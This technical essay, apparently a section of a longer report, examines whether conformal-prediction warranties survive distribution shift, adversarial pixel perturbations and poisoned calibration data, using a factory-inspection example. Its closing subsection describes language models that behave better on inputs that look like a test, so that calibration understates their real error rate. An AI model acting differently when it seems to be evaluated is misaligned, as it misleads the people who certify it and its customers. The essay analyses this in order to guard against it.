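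Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested the filter on systems that search Wikipedia several times before answering. These are their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at a 95% target, on three public collections of questions:

| Questions | Answers with no unsupported claim, before filtering | Questions still answered after filtering | Claims kept | Remaining answers with no unsupported claim |
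|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

The method counts an empty answer as correct. On Natural Questions, this gives a success rate of about 98%, well above the target, although 83% of the questions got no answer and 11% of the remaining answers contained an unsupported claim. Some of the empty answers may be due to the small samples. Each calibration used only 30 questions, so the 95% cut-off was the highest of the 30 thresholds. But the filter also removed many claims in an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Across two models and three datasets, it kept 20–60% of claims at a 90% target and 4–31% at 95%.

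### What counts as an error, and on which prompts?

The theorem holds for whatever definition of a correct claim the seller chooses. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct, so a biography could call its subject a great writer without that counting as an error. In Rehman and Yeh's tests, a claim counted as correct if the model's own checking step classified it as supported by the sources, so any mistakes in that step carry over to the guarantee.

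Omissions don't count as errors under any of these definitions. Filtering could remove a true warning that a drug causes dependence from an answer comparing it with another drug, and the answer would still count as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore also measure how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many keep enough correct information to answer the question (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026). A warranty could set a minimum for either measure.

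Judging each claim separately also works badly for reasoning, because a correct step may make no sense once the filter has deleted the steps before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore also requires the remaining claims to follow from one another. This method needs a map of which claims depend on which, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that a correct map may be unavailable in practice.

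The choice of prompts matters as much as the definition, because the guarantee is an average over prompts like those in the calibration set. In the table above, the same model with the same target answered three times as many TriviaQA questions as Natural Questions. Rehman and Yeh selected only questions for which they could extract evidence from Wikipedia, so their figures leave out questions that the source material cannot answer. A law firm that buys such a system would need calibration prompts from its own files, because a guarantee calibrated on general-knowledge questions could hold exactly as stated even if most of the answers the firm received contained an error.

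## Do the guarantees hold when deployment data differ from calibration data?

Calibrating on a customer's own cases helps only while those cases stay the same. Suppose that 50 of our factory's 1,000 calibration parts were shiny steel, and that the system errs on 24% of shiny parts and 4% of the others, or 5% overall. The factory then changes its supplier, and half of its parts are now shiny. The model, the cut-off and the error rate for each type of part haven't changed, but the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 4% = 14%. The seller should expect about 140 errors in a month of 1,000 parts and will owe €10,000 almost every month.

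The proof for split conformal prediction assumes that the new part's score is equally likely to take any rank. This assumption fails when the line carries more shiny parts than it did during calibration. Shiny parts tend to have high scores because the model gives their correct class a low probability, so the new score is above the cut-off 14% of the time instead of 5%. Checking the calibration data would not detect this increase, because they are the same 1,000 parts as before.

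### A limit based on distance

A simple argument limits the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Once the seller has fixed the cut-off, "the set lacks the correct class" is one such event, so a shift of distance d can raise its probability by at most d:

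error rate in deployment ≤ α + d.

If the total variation distance d between the calibration and deployment distributions is 0.03, the error rate in deployment is at most 8% for a 5% target. PAC-style guarantees weaken in the same way. If the risk was at most ε with 95% confidence, it is at most ε + d after the shift, with the same confidence. If the loss can be as large as B, the bound is ε + B × d.

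The actual error rate can come close to this limit. If 3% of the parts come from a new mould and the system gets every one of them wrong, the error rate is 0.97 × 5% + 3% = 7.85%. To keep the 5% promise under any shift of this size, a seller can calibrate for 2%, which leaves 19 calibration parts above the cut-off instead of 49. At a distance of 0.05, the seller would have to calibrate for 0%, so the system would have to return every class.

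For large shifts, the limit is often too loose to be useful. The change of steel has a distance of 0.45, because the share of shiny parts rises from 5% to 50%. The limit is therefore 50%, while the actual error rate is 14%. The limit covers the worst case, in which the system gets all the additional shiny parts wrong.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that also covers gradual drift and data that depend on each other. They compare the full sequence of calibration parts and the new part with the same sequence after swapping the new part with calibration part i. If the total variation distance between those two sequences is dᵢ, the loss of coverage is at most

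(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where the w's are weights between 0 and 1 that the seller chooses in advance. Equal weights give ordinary conformal prediction.

For independent parts, the swap distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two parts' distributions. The d appears twice because a swap puts two parts out of place. If d is 0.03 for every calibration part, this bound allows an error rate of 10.9%. The simpler limit of 8% is therefore better when all the calibration parts come from one distribution and the new part is drawn independently from another. The general bound is more useful when old calibration parts differ more from today's production than recent ones do.

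Suppose the distance from the next part grows steadily with age and reaches 0.05 for a part made 1,000 parts ago. With equal weights the bound allows a loss of 5 percentage points. If each part instead gets 99% of the weight of the part after it, the bound falls to about 1 point, because the system now relies mostly on the last few hundred parts. Barber and colleagues tested fading weights on electricity data from Australia with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. (Other methods adjust the threshold after each observed error.)

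These bounds depend on the distance between the calibration and deployment data, which the seller does not know. The 1,000 calibration parts all predate the shift, so they are compatible with a future in which nothing changes and with one in which every part is different. Photographs of the new parts are of limited help, because no two photographs are identical and the raw samples never overlap. Barber and colleagues show that the seller can instead use the distance between scores, which ignores changes that make no difference to the model, such as a new background colour. But each score is calculated for the correct class, so the seller needs labels for the new parts, and with enough labels it could count the errors directly.

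The distance limit is therefore useful for considering hypothetical scenarios when setting a threshold or a price. Neither bound shows whether coverage will be too low or too high, and Barber and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance without more assumptions.

### Reweighting the calibration data

The seller can do better if it knows what kind of shift has occurred. The change of steel is a covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of photographs has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

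The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio w(x), which measures how much more common that input is in deployment than in calibration. Shiny parts rise from 5% to 50%, so their weight is 10. The others fall from 95% to 50%, so theirs is about 0.53. For a new part x, calibration part i receives the share

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The cut-off is the lowest score at which the combined share of calibration parts with that score or less reaches 95%. The new part also has a share, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely high.

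This works because the original proof used exchangeability only to calculate the chance that each of the 1,001 parts, once mixed up, is the new one. Under exchangeability, that chance is 1 in 1,001. After a covariate shift, a shiny part is more likely to be the new one, and its chance is exactly its share in the formula. The rest of the proof still holds with these new chances.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test cases, set a 90% coverage target and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true likelihood ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

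The price is a loss of precision. When a new part is shiny, at most four of the 50 shiny calibration parts can score above the cut-off, so a handful of parts largely determines where it lies. A common rule of thumb expresses this as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the factory this is

(50 × 10 + 950 × 0.53)² / (50 × 10² + 950 × 0.53²) ≈ 190.

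The 1,000 old parts are worth about as much as 190 labelled parts from the new production. With 190 parts and a 5% target, the chance that the true error rate exceeds 6% is about 19%, compared with 8% for 1,000. If inspecting 190 new parts is affordable, the seller may prefer to do that, since it requires no assumption about the kind of shift. (The fading weights in the drift example have a similar effective size, about 200.)

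Weighting can loosen the guarantee much more for losses that do not always fall as the system becomes more cautious. The correction that Aldirawi and colleagues derived for such losses grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, the correction was 5.6 percentage points, and a largest weight of 10 raises it to 56 points. Reducing it to 5.6 points again would take 100,000 cases.

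Weighting also requires the calibration data to include enough of each type of part seen in deployment. If a type is more than about 53 times as common in deployment as in calibration, a single part of that type carries more than 5% of the total weight, and the system has to return every class. This is safe, but it leaves all those parts to the human inspector. If the type never occurs in calibration, no finite weight exists for it.

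The more dangerous weakness is that the likelihood ratio has to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. With one type of classifier, p was sometimes exactly 1, which made the weight infinite, so they limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99. This happened with only five input variables, whereas a small photograph has thousands of pixels.

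### When the mix of classes changes

Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the kinds of photographs within each class do not. For example, a worn mould could raise the share of cracked parts from 2% to 10%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts the weighting method to this case. Each part's weight is its class's new share divided by the old one, so a cracked part has a weight of 5 and the others about 0.92. Since the new part's class is unknown, the system calculates a separate cut-off for each candidate answer.

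If the true shares are known, coverage is at least 95%. Otherwise the seller can estimate the shares from unlabelled photographs and the model's known error rates. Suppose the model's top answer is "cracked" for 90% of cracked parts and 1% of the rest. If the model now gives that answer for 9.9% of all parts, the share of cracked parts must be about 10%, because 0.9 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 9.9%.

With estimated shares, however, Podkopaev and Ramdas could prove the guarantee only as the sample size approaches infinity. In a test on wine quality, they changed the shares of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target, the correction with true weights closely matched it, and the correction with estimated weights did slightly worse. A PAC-style guarantee must also account for the uncertainty in the estimates. According to *PAC Prediction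 Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), a rigorous guarantee requires measuring the uncertainty in every part of the system.

Calibrating each class separately avoids the need to estimate the mix of classes in deployment. If the error rate is at most 5% within every class, it is at most 5% for any mix of them. This makes separate calibration the more robust choice for a warranty if the seller can collect enough examples of the rare classes.

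Like covariate shift, label shift is an assumption. If a new lamp casts shadows that look like cracks, the model will also predict "cracked" more often, and the calculation above will show an increase in cracked parts when there was none.

### Preparing for the worst case

A seller who can't predict the kind of shift can try to prepare for all shifts up to a certain size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, choose the cut-off so that coverage stays on target for every distribution within a given distance ρ of the calibration data. They measure distance with a family of formulas called f-divergences. One member of the family, the chi-square divergence, is the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where w is the likelihood ratio. If the error rate before the shift is a, the worst possible rate afterwards is

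a + √(ρ × a × (1 − a)).

The seller picks a so that this equals 5%. The table compares the formula with the other approaches for three versions of the change in steel. Each row starts from 5% shiny parts and the original cut-off.

| Share of shiny parts in deployment | Actual error rate without any correction | Limit from total variation | Effective sample with weighting | Error rate to aim for, to be safe against every shift this large |
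|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10% | 950 | 1.9% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 679 | 0.44% |
| 50% | 14% | 50% | 190 | 0.06% |

In the last row, 1,000 calibration parts are too few for the target, so the system has to return every class. The weighted method can handle the same shift because it takes into account that the new parts are shiny. The worst-case method must also allow for an equally large shift towards whichever parts are hardest for the model.

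The result therefore depends heavily on ρ. Cauchois and colleagues propose considering many plausible directions of shift and choosing ρ so that, in most of those directions, coverage is good on every large enough subgroup of the data. This gives ρ an empirical basis, but the subgroups come from existing data, so a seller who has never seen a casting from the new supplier cannot learn from them how badly the model will do on one.

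### How well does weighting work with estimated weights?

Two 2026 studies tested guarantees in the realistic case where the seller has to estimate the weights. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, sought a PAC-style guarantee that the error rate would be at most 10% in at least 95% of calibrations. Their method gives the calibration cases random weights to generate many plausible versions of the data, multiplies those random weights by the estimated likelihood ratios, and picks the least cautious threshold that keeps the error rate at or below 10% in 95% of the versions.

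They compared it with the risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues, without any weighting, and with weighted conformal risk control, which only bounds the average. These are the shares of trials in which the true or measured error rate exceeded 10%:

| Test | Unweighted PAC method | Weighted average method | Lou and Luo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated numerical predictions | 85% | 43% | 5.0% |
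| Household wealth from satellite images, in new countries | 26% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Photographs of clothing, with more hard cases | 100% | 45% | 6.5% |

The weighted average method met its guarantee, with a mean error rate below 10% in all three tests, but many individual calibrations missed the target. A warranty based on a single calibration therefore has the same problem as before the shift. The stronger protection required moderately larger prediction sets. On the clothing photographs, the average set grew from 2.7 classes out of ten with the unweighted method to 3.4.

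In a fourth test, with a 40% target, the unweighted method did worse with more calibration data. It missed the target in 6% of trials with ten calibration cases and in every trial with 250. With few cases, its safety margin happened to be wide enough to cover the error from the shift. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, but the error stays the same size, so a seller with a large calibration set can be very confident in a wrong figure.

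Lou and Luo also bound the damage from bad weights. With high probability, the error rate is at most

α + (weight error × variation in difficulty) + concept shift + sampling error.

The weight error is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true weights. The variation in difficulty is half the gap between the error rates of the hardest and easiest inputs. Suppose the seller believes that 30% of the new parts are shiny when 50% are. The weight error is 0.4. At the original cut-off, the error rate is 24% on shiny parts and 4% on the others, so the variation in difficulty is 10 points. Their product is 4 points, which is the difference between the 10% error rate the seller would calculate and the true rate of 14%. If the system had the same error rate on all parts, wrong weights would not change the result.

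Nobody can measure the weight error in the field, and it can be large without any warning. On the clothing photographs, the 6.5% in the table came from a second classifier that used the model's class probabilities and summary measures of its uncertainty. When Lou and Luo gave this second classifier only the class probabilities, the estimated weights were too even and the failure rate rose to 28%. The effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the full sample, so this usual check did not reveal the problem.

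Liu and colleagues' certificate covers limits on both errors and referrals. They proved that if the seller knows only an upper bound on the weights, no valid procedure can reliably certify both limits in every case where both are achievable, however much data it collects. Their method therefore assumes that the weights are constant within each group on a fixed list, and estimates one weight per group.

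The simulations covered 1,024 combinations of shift and promise, each repeated at least 1,000 times. The procedure issued certificates in 583 combinations with known weights but only 8 with estimated weights, and neither version ever certified a false promise. A worst-case method issued no certificates. A method that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 combinations, but failed significantly more often than allowed in 662 of them. In one setting, certifying every time took about 16,000 cases with known weights and just over a million with estimated weights, although part of that difference comes from other features of the two versions.

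Liu and colleagues then calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and used NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, as the deployment data. The promise was to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The procedure did not certify this in any of the 2,000 runs, half of them with the language model Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This was reasonable, since the answer labels later showed that Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions, and DeepSeek about 21%, while keeping to the 10% error limit. The method that assumed its estimates were correct approved Llama in 99.9% of the Llama runs, and about 28% of the answers were wrong.

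Such a refusal is useful to a seller because it comes before the contract is signed and requires no labels from the new customer. But it also means a warranty on shifted data may need far more evidence than the same warranty on unshifted data, even when the promise is true.

### Concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs

All of these estimates rely on unlabeled inputs, so they cannot detect an arbitrary change in the correct answers. Suppose tighter tolerances change the correct class of 8% of parts from "sound" to "scratched". If the system returns only "sound" for these parts, which used to be correct, its error rate rises from 5% to 13%. The photographs, the model's scores, the set sizes and the estimated weights all stay the same.

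Any test that uses only this information receives the same data whether or not the tolerances have changed, so it raises an alarm equally often in both cases. Making the test more sensitive would increase false alarms as much as correct ones, and collecting more photographs would not help. This is why the concept-shift term in Lou and Luo's bound cannot be estimated from unlabelled data, and why they conclude that only an audit with labels can show whether concept shift has occurred.

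Some concept shifts come with visible changes. A new product line may alter both the photographs and the standards for judging them, and an alarm based on the photographs would then give the seller a reason to inspect some parts. But the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the warranty still holds. A contract can partly address this problem by requiring the factory to report changes in its standards, since the factory will know about a new tolerance before any statistic could reveal it.

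### When the system changes its own data

Sometimes deploying the system causes the shift. If a bank reveals its rule for approving loans, applicants change their behaviour to satisfy it, and the bank's old data no longer describe the people who apply. Researchers call this performativity. It makes calibration circular, because the seller needs data from the deployed system to choose the threshold, and the threshold changes the data.

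Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, define the risk of a threshold λ as its expected loss on the data that appear when λ is in use. Their guarantee has the familiar PAC form, applied to this risk. The procedure starts with the safest threshold, such as sending every application to a human, and then repeats these steps:

1. Use the current threshold and collect a fresh labelled sample.
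2. For each less cautious threshold, calculate the loss on that sample, then add a margin for sampling error and a margin of τ times the distance between the two thresholds.
3. Move to the least cautious threshold for which the total is at most α.
4. Stop when the moves become too small to matter.

The margin in τ covers the still unobserved reaction to the next threshold. It works only if that reaction is gradual. Li and colleagues assume that the distribution of losses changes by at most γ times the change in the threshold, and that τ is at least γ. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold used along the way is safe. The final threshold is also not needlessly cautious, because its risk is within a chosen distance of α.

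They tested this on a public credit-scoring dataset with simulated reactions. Applicants could lower their predicted probability of serious late payment by up to 0.3 if this was enough to get them approved automatically. The loss counted risky applicants whom the system approved. The risk limit was 30% at 90% confidence, with 2,000 labelled cases per round. The sensitivity γ was at most 1.38, so lowering the threshold by 0.05 could raise the risk by about 7 percentage points. The procedure kept the risk under control when τ was at least 1.38, and also with some smaller values.

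The applicants in this test appeared safer, but their actual risk did not fall. The same score therefore corresponded to a higher risk than before, which is a concept shift, and reweighting the old cases by their inputs would not have corrected it. The procedure could handle the shift because it collected new labels in every round. This need for new labels makes it hard to use for a real loan warranty, since a default may appear years after the approval.

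The other difficulty is knowing γ. Li and colleagues measured it in a simulation they designed, and they suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field, but a bank does not know how strongly its applicants will react. If applicants ignore a small change in the rule and then react all at once when someone publishes a guide to passing it, a τ based on their earlier behaviour will be too small and the guarantee will not apply.

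## Do the guarantees hold against adversarial inputs?

A loan applicant who adapts to a bank's rule changes the data. An attacker goes further and searches for inputs on which the system fails. Suppose our factory's subcontractor, who earns more when parts pass as sound, supplies 100 of the 1,000 parts a month. The model, the cut-off and the wider population of castings have not changed since calibration, and the system still errs on 5% of that population. But the subcontractor has worked out which cracked parts the system passes as sound, and sends only those. The factory's error rate is now 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

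The subcontractor picks parts whose correct class scores above the cut-off, so the new part's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. Although each of these parts could have turned up in the calibration set, exchangeability fails because the subcontractor chooses them based on the model.

Capping the attacker's share of the inputs limits the damage from any attack, because the distance limit for distribution shift then applies. If the subcontractor can supply at most 1% of the parts, calibrating for 4% is enough to keep the 5% promise. This doesn't work for a system open to the public, where an attacker might send most of the inputs.

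Attackers can also alter inputs. Gendler, Weng and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attack used the model's internal workings to find the small pixel changes that would do the most harm. These changes reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 27%, against a target of 90%. On the larger ImageNet collection, with slightly bigger changes, coverage fell to 38%.

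The attacker changed each CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.125, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads a change of 0.125 evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each value moves by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which no person would notice.

The methods for distribution shift help little against adversarial inputs. Total variation does not account for the size of a change, so the distance between the distributions of clean and altered photographs can be 1, the maximum, even when the photographs look identical. Reweighting fails because the calibration set contains no altered photographs to weight more heavily.

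### Averaging over noise

Gendler and colleagues restored the guarantee with randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and averages the scores of the copies. If a class has an average score of s on the clean photograph, an alteration of length r or less can raise it to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For s = 0.80, r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84. Adding 0.5 gives 1.34, and Φ(1.34) is 0.91.

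The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and the alteration moves the centre of the cloud by half a standard deviation. For scores between 0 and 1 with a given starting average, the average rises most when all copies on one side of a flat boundary score 1, all copies on the other score 0, and the cloud moves at right angles to the boundary, towards the side that scores 1. If 80% of the original cloud is on that side, the boundary is 0.84 standard deviations from the centre. After the move it is 1.34 away, and 91% of the cloud is on that side. An average score of 0.80 can therefore rise to at most 0.91, whatever the model.

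Suppose the seller calibrates with averaged scores and gets a cut-off of 0.80. To protect against alterations up to 0.125, the seller raises the cut-off to 0.91, so the system returns every class with an average probability of at least 0.09 instead of 0.20. For a photograph with average probabilities of 0.62 for "sound", 0.30 for "scratched" and 0.06 for "cracked", the system still returns the set "sound or scratched". To protect against alterations up to 0.25, the seller would have to raise the cut-off to 0.967, and the set would also include "cracked".

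By exchangeability, as in the ordinary proof, the correct class scores at most 0.80 before the attack with a probability of at least 95%. The added step is that whenever it does, its score after the attack is at most 0.91. The guarantee covers every method of attack, including ones not yet invented, but before the attack the part must be exchangeable with the calibration parts. It therefore holds if a subcontractor alters photographs of ordinary parts, but not if the subcontractor hand-picks the parts.

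In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, coverage under attack was slightly above the 90% target. With more noise, the cut-off has to rise less, but the photographs are harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2r worked well, as long as the model had also been trained on noisy images.

A seller can also keep the old cut-off and calculate the worst-case coverage. An average score of 0.63 can rise to at most 0.80 under an alteration of 0.125. If 880 of the 1,000 calibration parts score 0.63 or less, coverage under attack is at least 880/1,001, or about 88%. Such attacks could therefore raise the error rate to about 12%, and the seller can set the warranted level or the price accordingly.

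### Repairing the proof

The bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can only average a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues used 256 on CIFAR-10. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out that the guarantee is invalid without an allowance for this sampling error. One could add a confidence bound for every calibration case, but the chance that all the bounds hold can fall quickly as the number of cases grows. With 10,000 cases and 99.9% confidence in each, it could be as low as 0.0045%.

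Their solution treats the 256-copy average as the score itself. These scores are still exchangeable because the system draws the noise the same way for every case. Only the new case then needs the allowance, once before the attack and once after. With 256 copies and 99.9% confidence, each allowance is 0.116 by Hoeffding's inequality. The first allowance raises the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.916, the attack can raise it to 0.970, and the second allowance raises it to 1.086. No score can exceed 1, so the system returns every class.

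In practice too, the original method with the repaired proof returned all ten labels for every CIFAR-10 image. Yan and colleagues used 500 extra labelled images to reshape the scores so that fewer fell just above the cut-off, which reduced the average to 2.29 labels. Using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced it further, to 1.82.

### Cheaper and tighter methods

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) replaces the noise with a neural network verifier, a program that calculates limits on a model's output over all inputs in a given range. The seller can run the verifier on each new input or, to keep the system as fast as before, only on the calibration data. The method also works with other limits on how much an attacker can change the input, such as a maximum change to any single pixel, and with numerical predictions. However, it needs access to the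 model's weights, and for large networks the calculation becomes infeasible or the output limits become too loose to be useful. On CIFAR-10, the verifier took about 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing.

Other researchers made smoothing more efficient. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) tightened the bound by using the whole distribution of scores across the noisy copies instead of only their average. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) used only a yes-or-no result for each noisy copy, where a class passes if it scores below a threshold. They set the threshold so that, for the target share of calibration images, the correct class passes on at least 60% of copies. With σ = 0.25, an alteration of 0.125 cannot reduce 60% to less than 40%, so the system returns every class that passes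 on at least 40% of copies. The whole system needs this calculation only once. Yes-or-no results also allow the exact binomial bound in place of Hoeffding's, so about 150 copies can be enough.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses only one noisy copy of each input and applies the smoothing bound to the coverage of the whole procedure. If coverage on noisy inputs is c, then coverage under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). To promise 95% coverage under attack in the factory with r/σ = 0.5, the seller adds noise once to each photograph and calibrates for 98.4% coverage on the noisy photographs.

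These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target:

| Method | Length of alteration covered | Noisy copies per image | Coverage | Average number of labels, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, original scores | 0.125 | 256 | 100% | 10 |
| Yan and colleagues, reshaped scores | 0.125 | 256 | at least 90%, by proof | 2.29 |
| *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* | 0.12 | 2,000 | 96.0% | 2.18 |
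| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | 0.12 | 2,000 | 95.0% | 1.95 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | 0.12 | 1 | 96.1% | 2.65 |
| Jeary and colleagues | 0.03 | none | 98.6% | 4.45 |

The comparison is only rough. Jeary and colleagues measured coverage under attack and used a model that had not been trained on noisy images, while the single-copy figure is for unaltered images. Yan and colleagues calibrated on thousands of images, but the two 2025 papers used a few hundred at most.

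The single-copy method gives somewhat larger sets but runs much faster. With a large image model, it took about one second per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with two minutes and 19 seconds for 128 copies. It also works with other losses. In a test on street scenes, the system had to mark the area where pedestrians might be and miss at most 15% of their pixels on average. Protecting against alterations of 0.06 enlarged the marked area from 19% to 25% of the image.

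But this guarantee is an average over freshly drawn noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed. An attacker can also keep trying. If a cracked part has a 5% chance of passing as sound each time, a subcontractor who can submit it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. A contract based on this method should therefore limit resubmissions.

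The method also needs enough calibration data. With σ = 0.25 and about 200 calibration images, it returned all ten labels for alterations of length 0.37, because it had to calibrate for 99.7% coverage and 200 scores are too few for that. With the factory's 1,000 parts and 5% target, the longest alteration it can cover is about 1.45 × σ.

Protection can reduce a system's usefulness more than the attacks do. In Jeary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the attack reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction only to 87.8%, with prediction sets averaging 1.72 labels per image. The protected sets were about 2.6 times as large, and the system would return similar sets for unaltered inputs too. A seller facing only such weak attacks might do better to forgo protection and pay for the extra errors. That would be risky, though, because a stronger attack might do more damage. In Gendler and colleagues'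 test, the unprotected system missed the correct label almost three times out of four when the adversarial change to the input had a length of 0.125.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that making conformal risk control robust requires finding the worst loss over all permitted alterations of each calibration case, which is itself a hard problem. It proposes less demanding "proxy certificates" that hold on average.

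### The perturbation set as a contract term

All of these guarantees cover a stated perturbation set, the alterations that the attacker is allowed to make. For invisible changes to pixels, a limit on the length of the change is a natural choice, and Gaussian noise can certify the resulting set. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that, if nothing is known about a classifier except its behaviour under such noise, the certified set is exactly a ball around the input.

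The factory's subcontractor has no reason to stay inside that ball. A coating that brightens a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by a fifth of the brightness range changes the image by a length of √(100 × 0.2²) = 2, which is 16 times the 0.125 limit. To keep r/σ at one half, the seller would need noise with a standard deviation of 4, four times the whole brightness range, which would hide the photograph completely. Someone who could edit the image file could replace it with a photograph of a sound part.

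Every change in the set also has to leave the correct answer unchanged, which makes the set hard to define outside images. Adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the correct answer, while rewriting every sentence may leave it the same. Malware detection and fraud screening, for which sellers already offer guarantees, have similar problems. A malware author can add thousands of unused instructions without changing what the program does, and a fraudster can vary the amount, time and delivery address of a payment. No single distance measures how hard these changes are for the attacker to make.

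Some sets fit such data better. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also covered inputs made of yes-or-no values, with separate limits on how many features the attacker can switch on and off. A malware detector could use this if adding a feature is easy but removing one would break the program. But in their experiments the attacker could add at most one feature and remove at most three, and a real attacker could make many more changes.

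The seller can instead base the score only on features that the attacker cannot change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) does this for systems that detect network break-ins. If every version of an input that the attacker can produce gets the same score, the guarantee is exact and the cut-off does not have to rise. In the factory, the seller could add an ultrasound test that a thin coating doesn't affect. The seller still needs a correct list of what the attacker can change, and may have to give up some useful features.

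The parties also can't check afterwards whether an attack was within the limit. Suppose the warranty excludes errors caused by alterations longer than 0.125. The factory has a photograph of the coated part but none of the same part uncoated, so nobody can measure the distance between the two images. An exclusion for conduct that an investigator can establish, such as coating the parts or moving the lamp, would be easier to apply. Alternatively, the seller can pay for all errors and use the perturbation set only to choose the cut-off.

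### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker can also tamper with the data the seller uses to compute the guarantee. Suppose the subcontractor persuades an inspector to replace the 30 highest-scoring parts in the calibration set with 30 easy ones. The 951st smallest score is now the one that was 921st. The average error rate on ordinary parts rises from 5% to 8%, although the seller followed the procedure correctly. False labels have a similar effect. If the inspector records a cracked part as "sound" and the model also predicts "sound", the part gets a low score when it should get a high one.

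If the seller knows that at most 30 of the 1,000 cases are false, it can correct for them by setting the cut-off at the 981st smallest score instead of the 951st, because changing 30 scores moves the cut-off by at most 30 ranks. With 50 or more false cases, the required rank is above 1,000 and the system has to return every class. When certifying a fixed system by counting errors, the seller can add 30 to the observed count, so the system passes only if the test finds at most eight errors instead of 38.

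Tighter bounds are possible if the attacker can make only limited changes to each case. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* gives guarantees that hold when calibration inputs and labels are altered. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) splits the calibration data into subsets, computes a prediction set from each, and returns the classes that appear in a majority of those sets. With five subsets, an attacker who can corrupt only two cannot outvote the other three. The method's certificates also cover flipped labels, and in image classification tests it kept the intended coverage on clean data. In the factory, however, splitting the data five ways would leave only 200 parts for setting each cut-off.

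These defences work only if there is a limit on how much of the data the attacker can reach. If the same inspector labels every part, that inspector can corrupt any of the labels, so splitting the data does not help. Having a second person relabel a random sample would be a better use of the money.

### Models that recognise a test

Calibration data can also be unrepresentative without an attacker, if a model behaves differently on inputs that look like a test. Suppose a language model errs on 2% of the cases that look like a test and 9% of the rest. If all 1,000 calibration cases look like a test, the seller will find about 20 errors, well under the 38 allowed for a 5% limit. Customers whose questions don't look like a test will see an error rate of 9%. Their questions may be just as hard as the test questions but lack cues such as tidy formatting or an artificial scenario.

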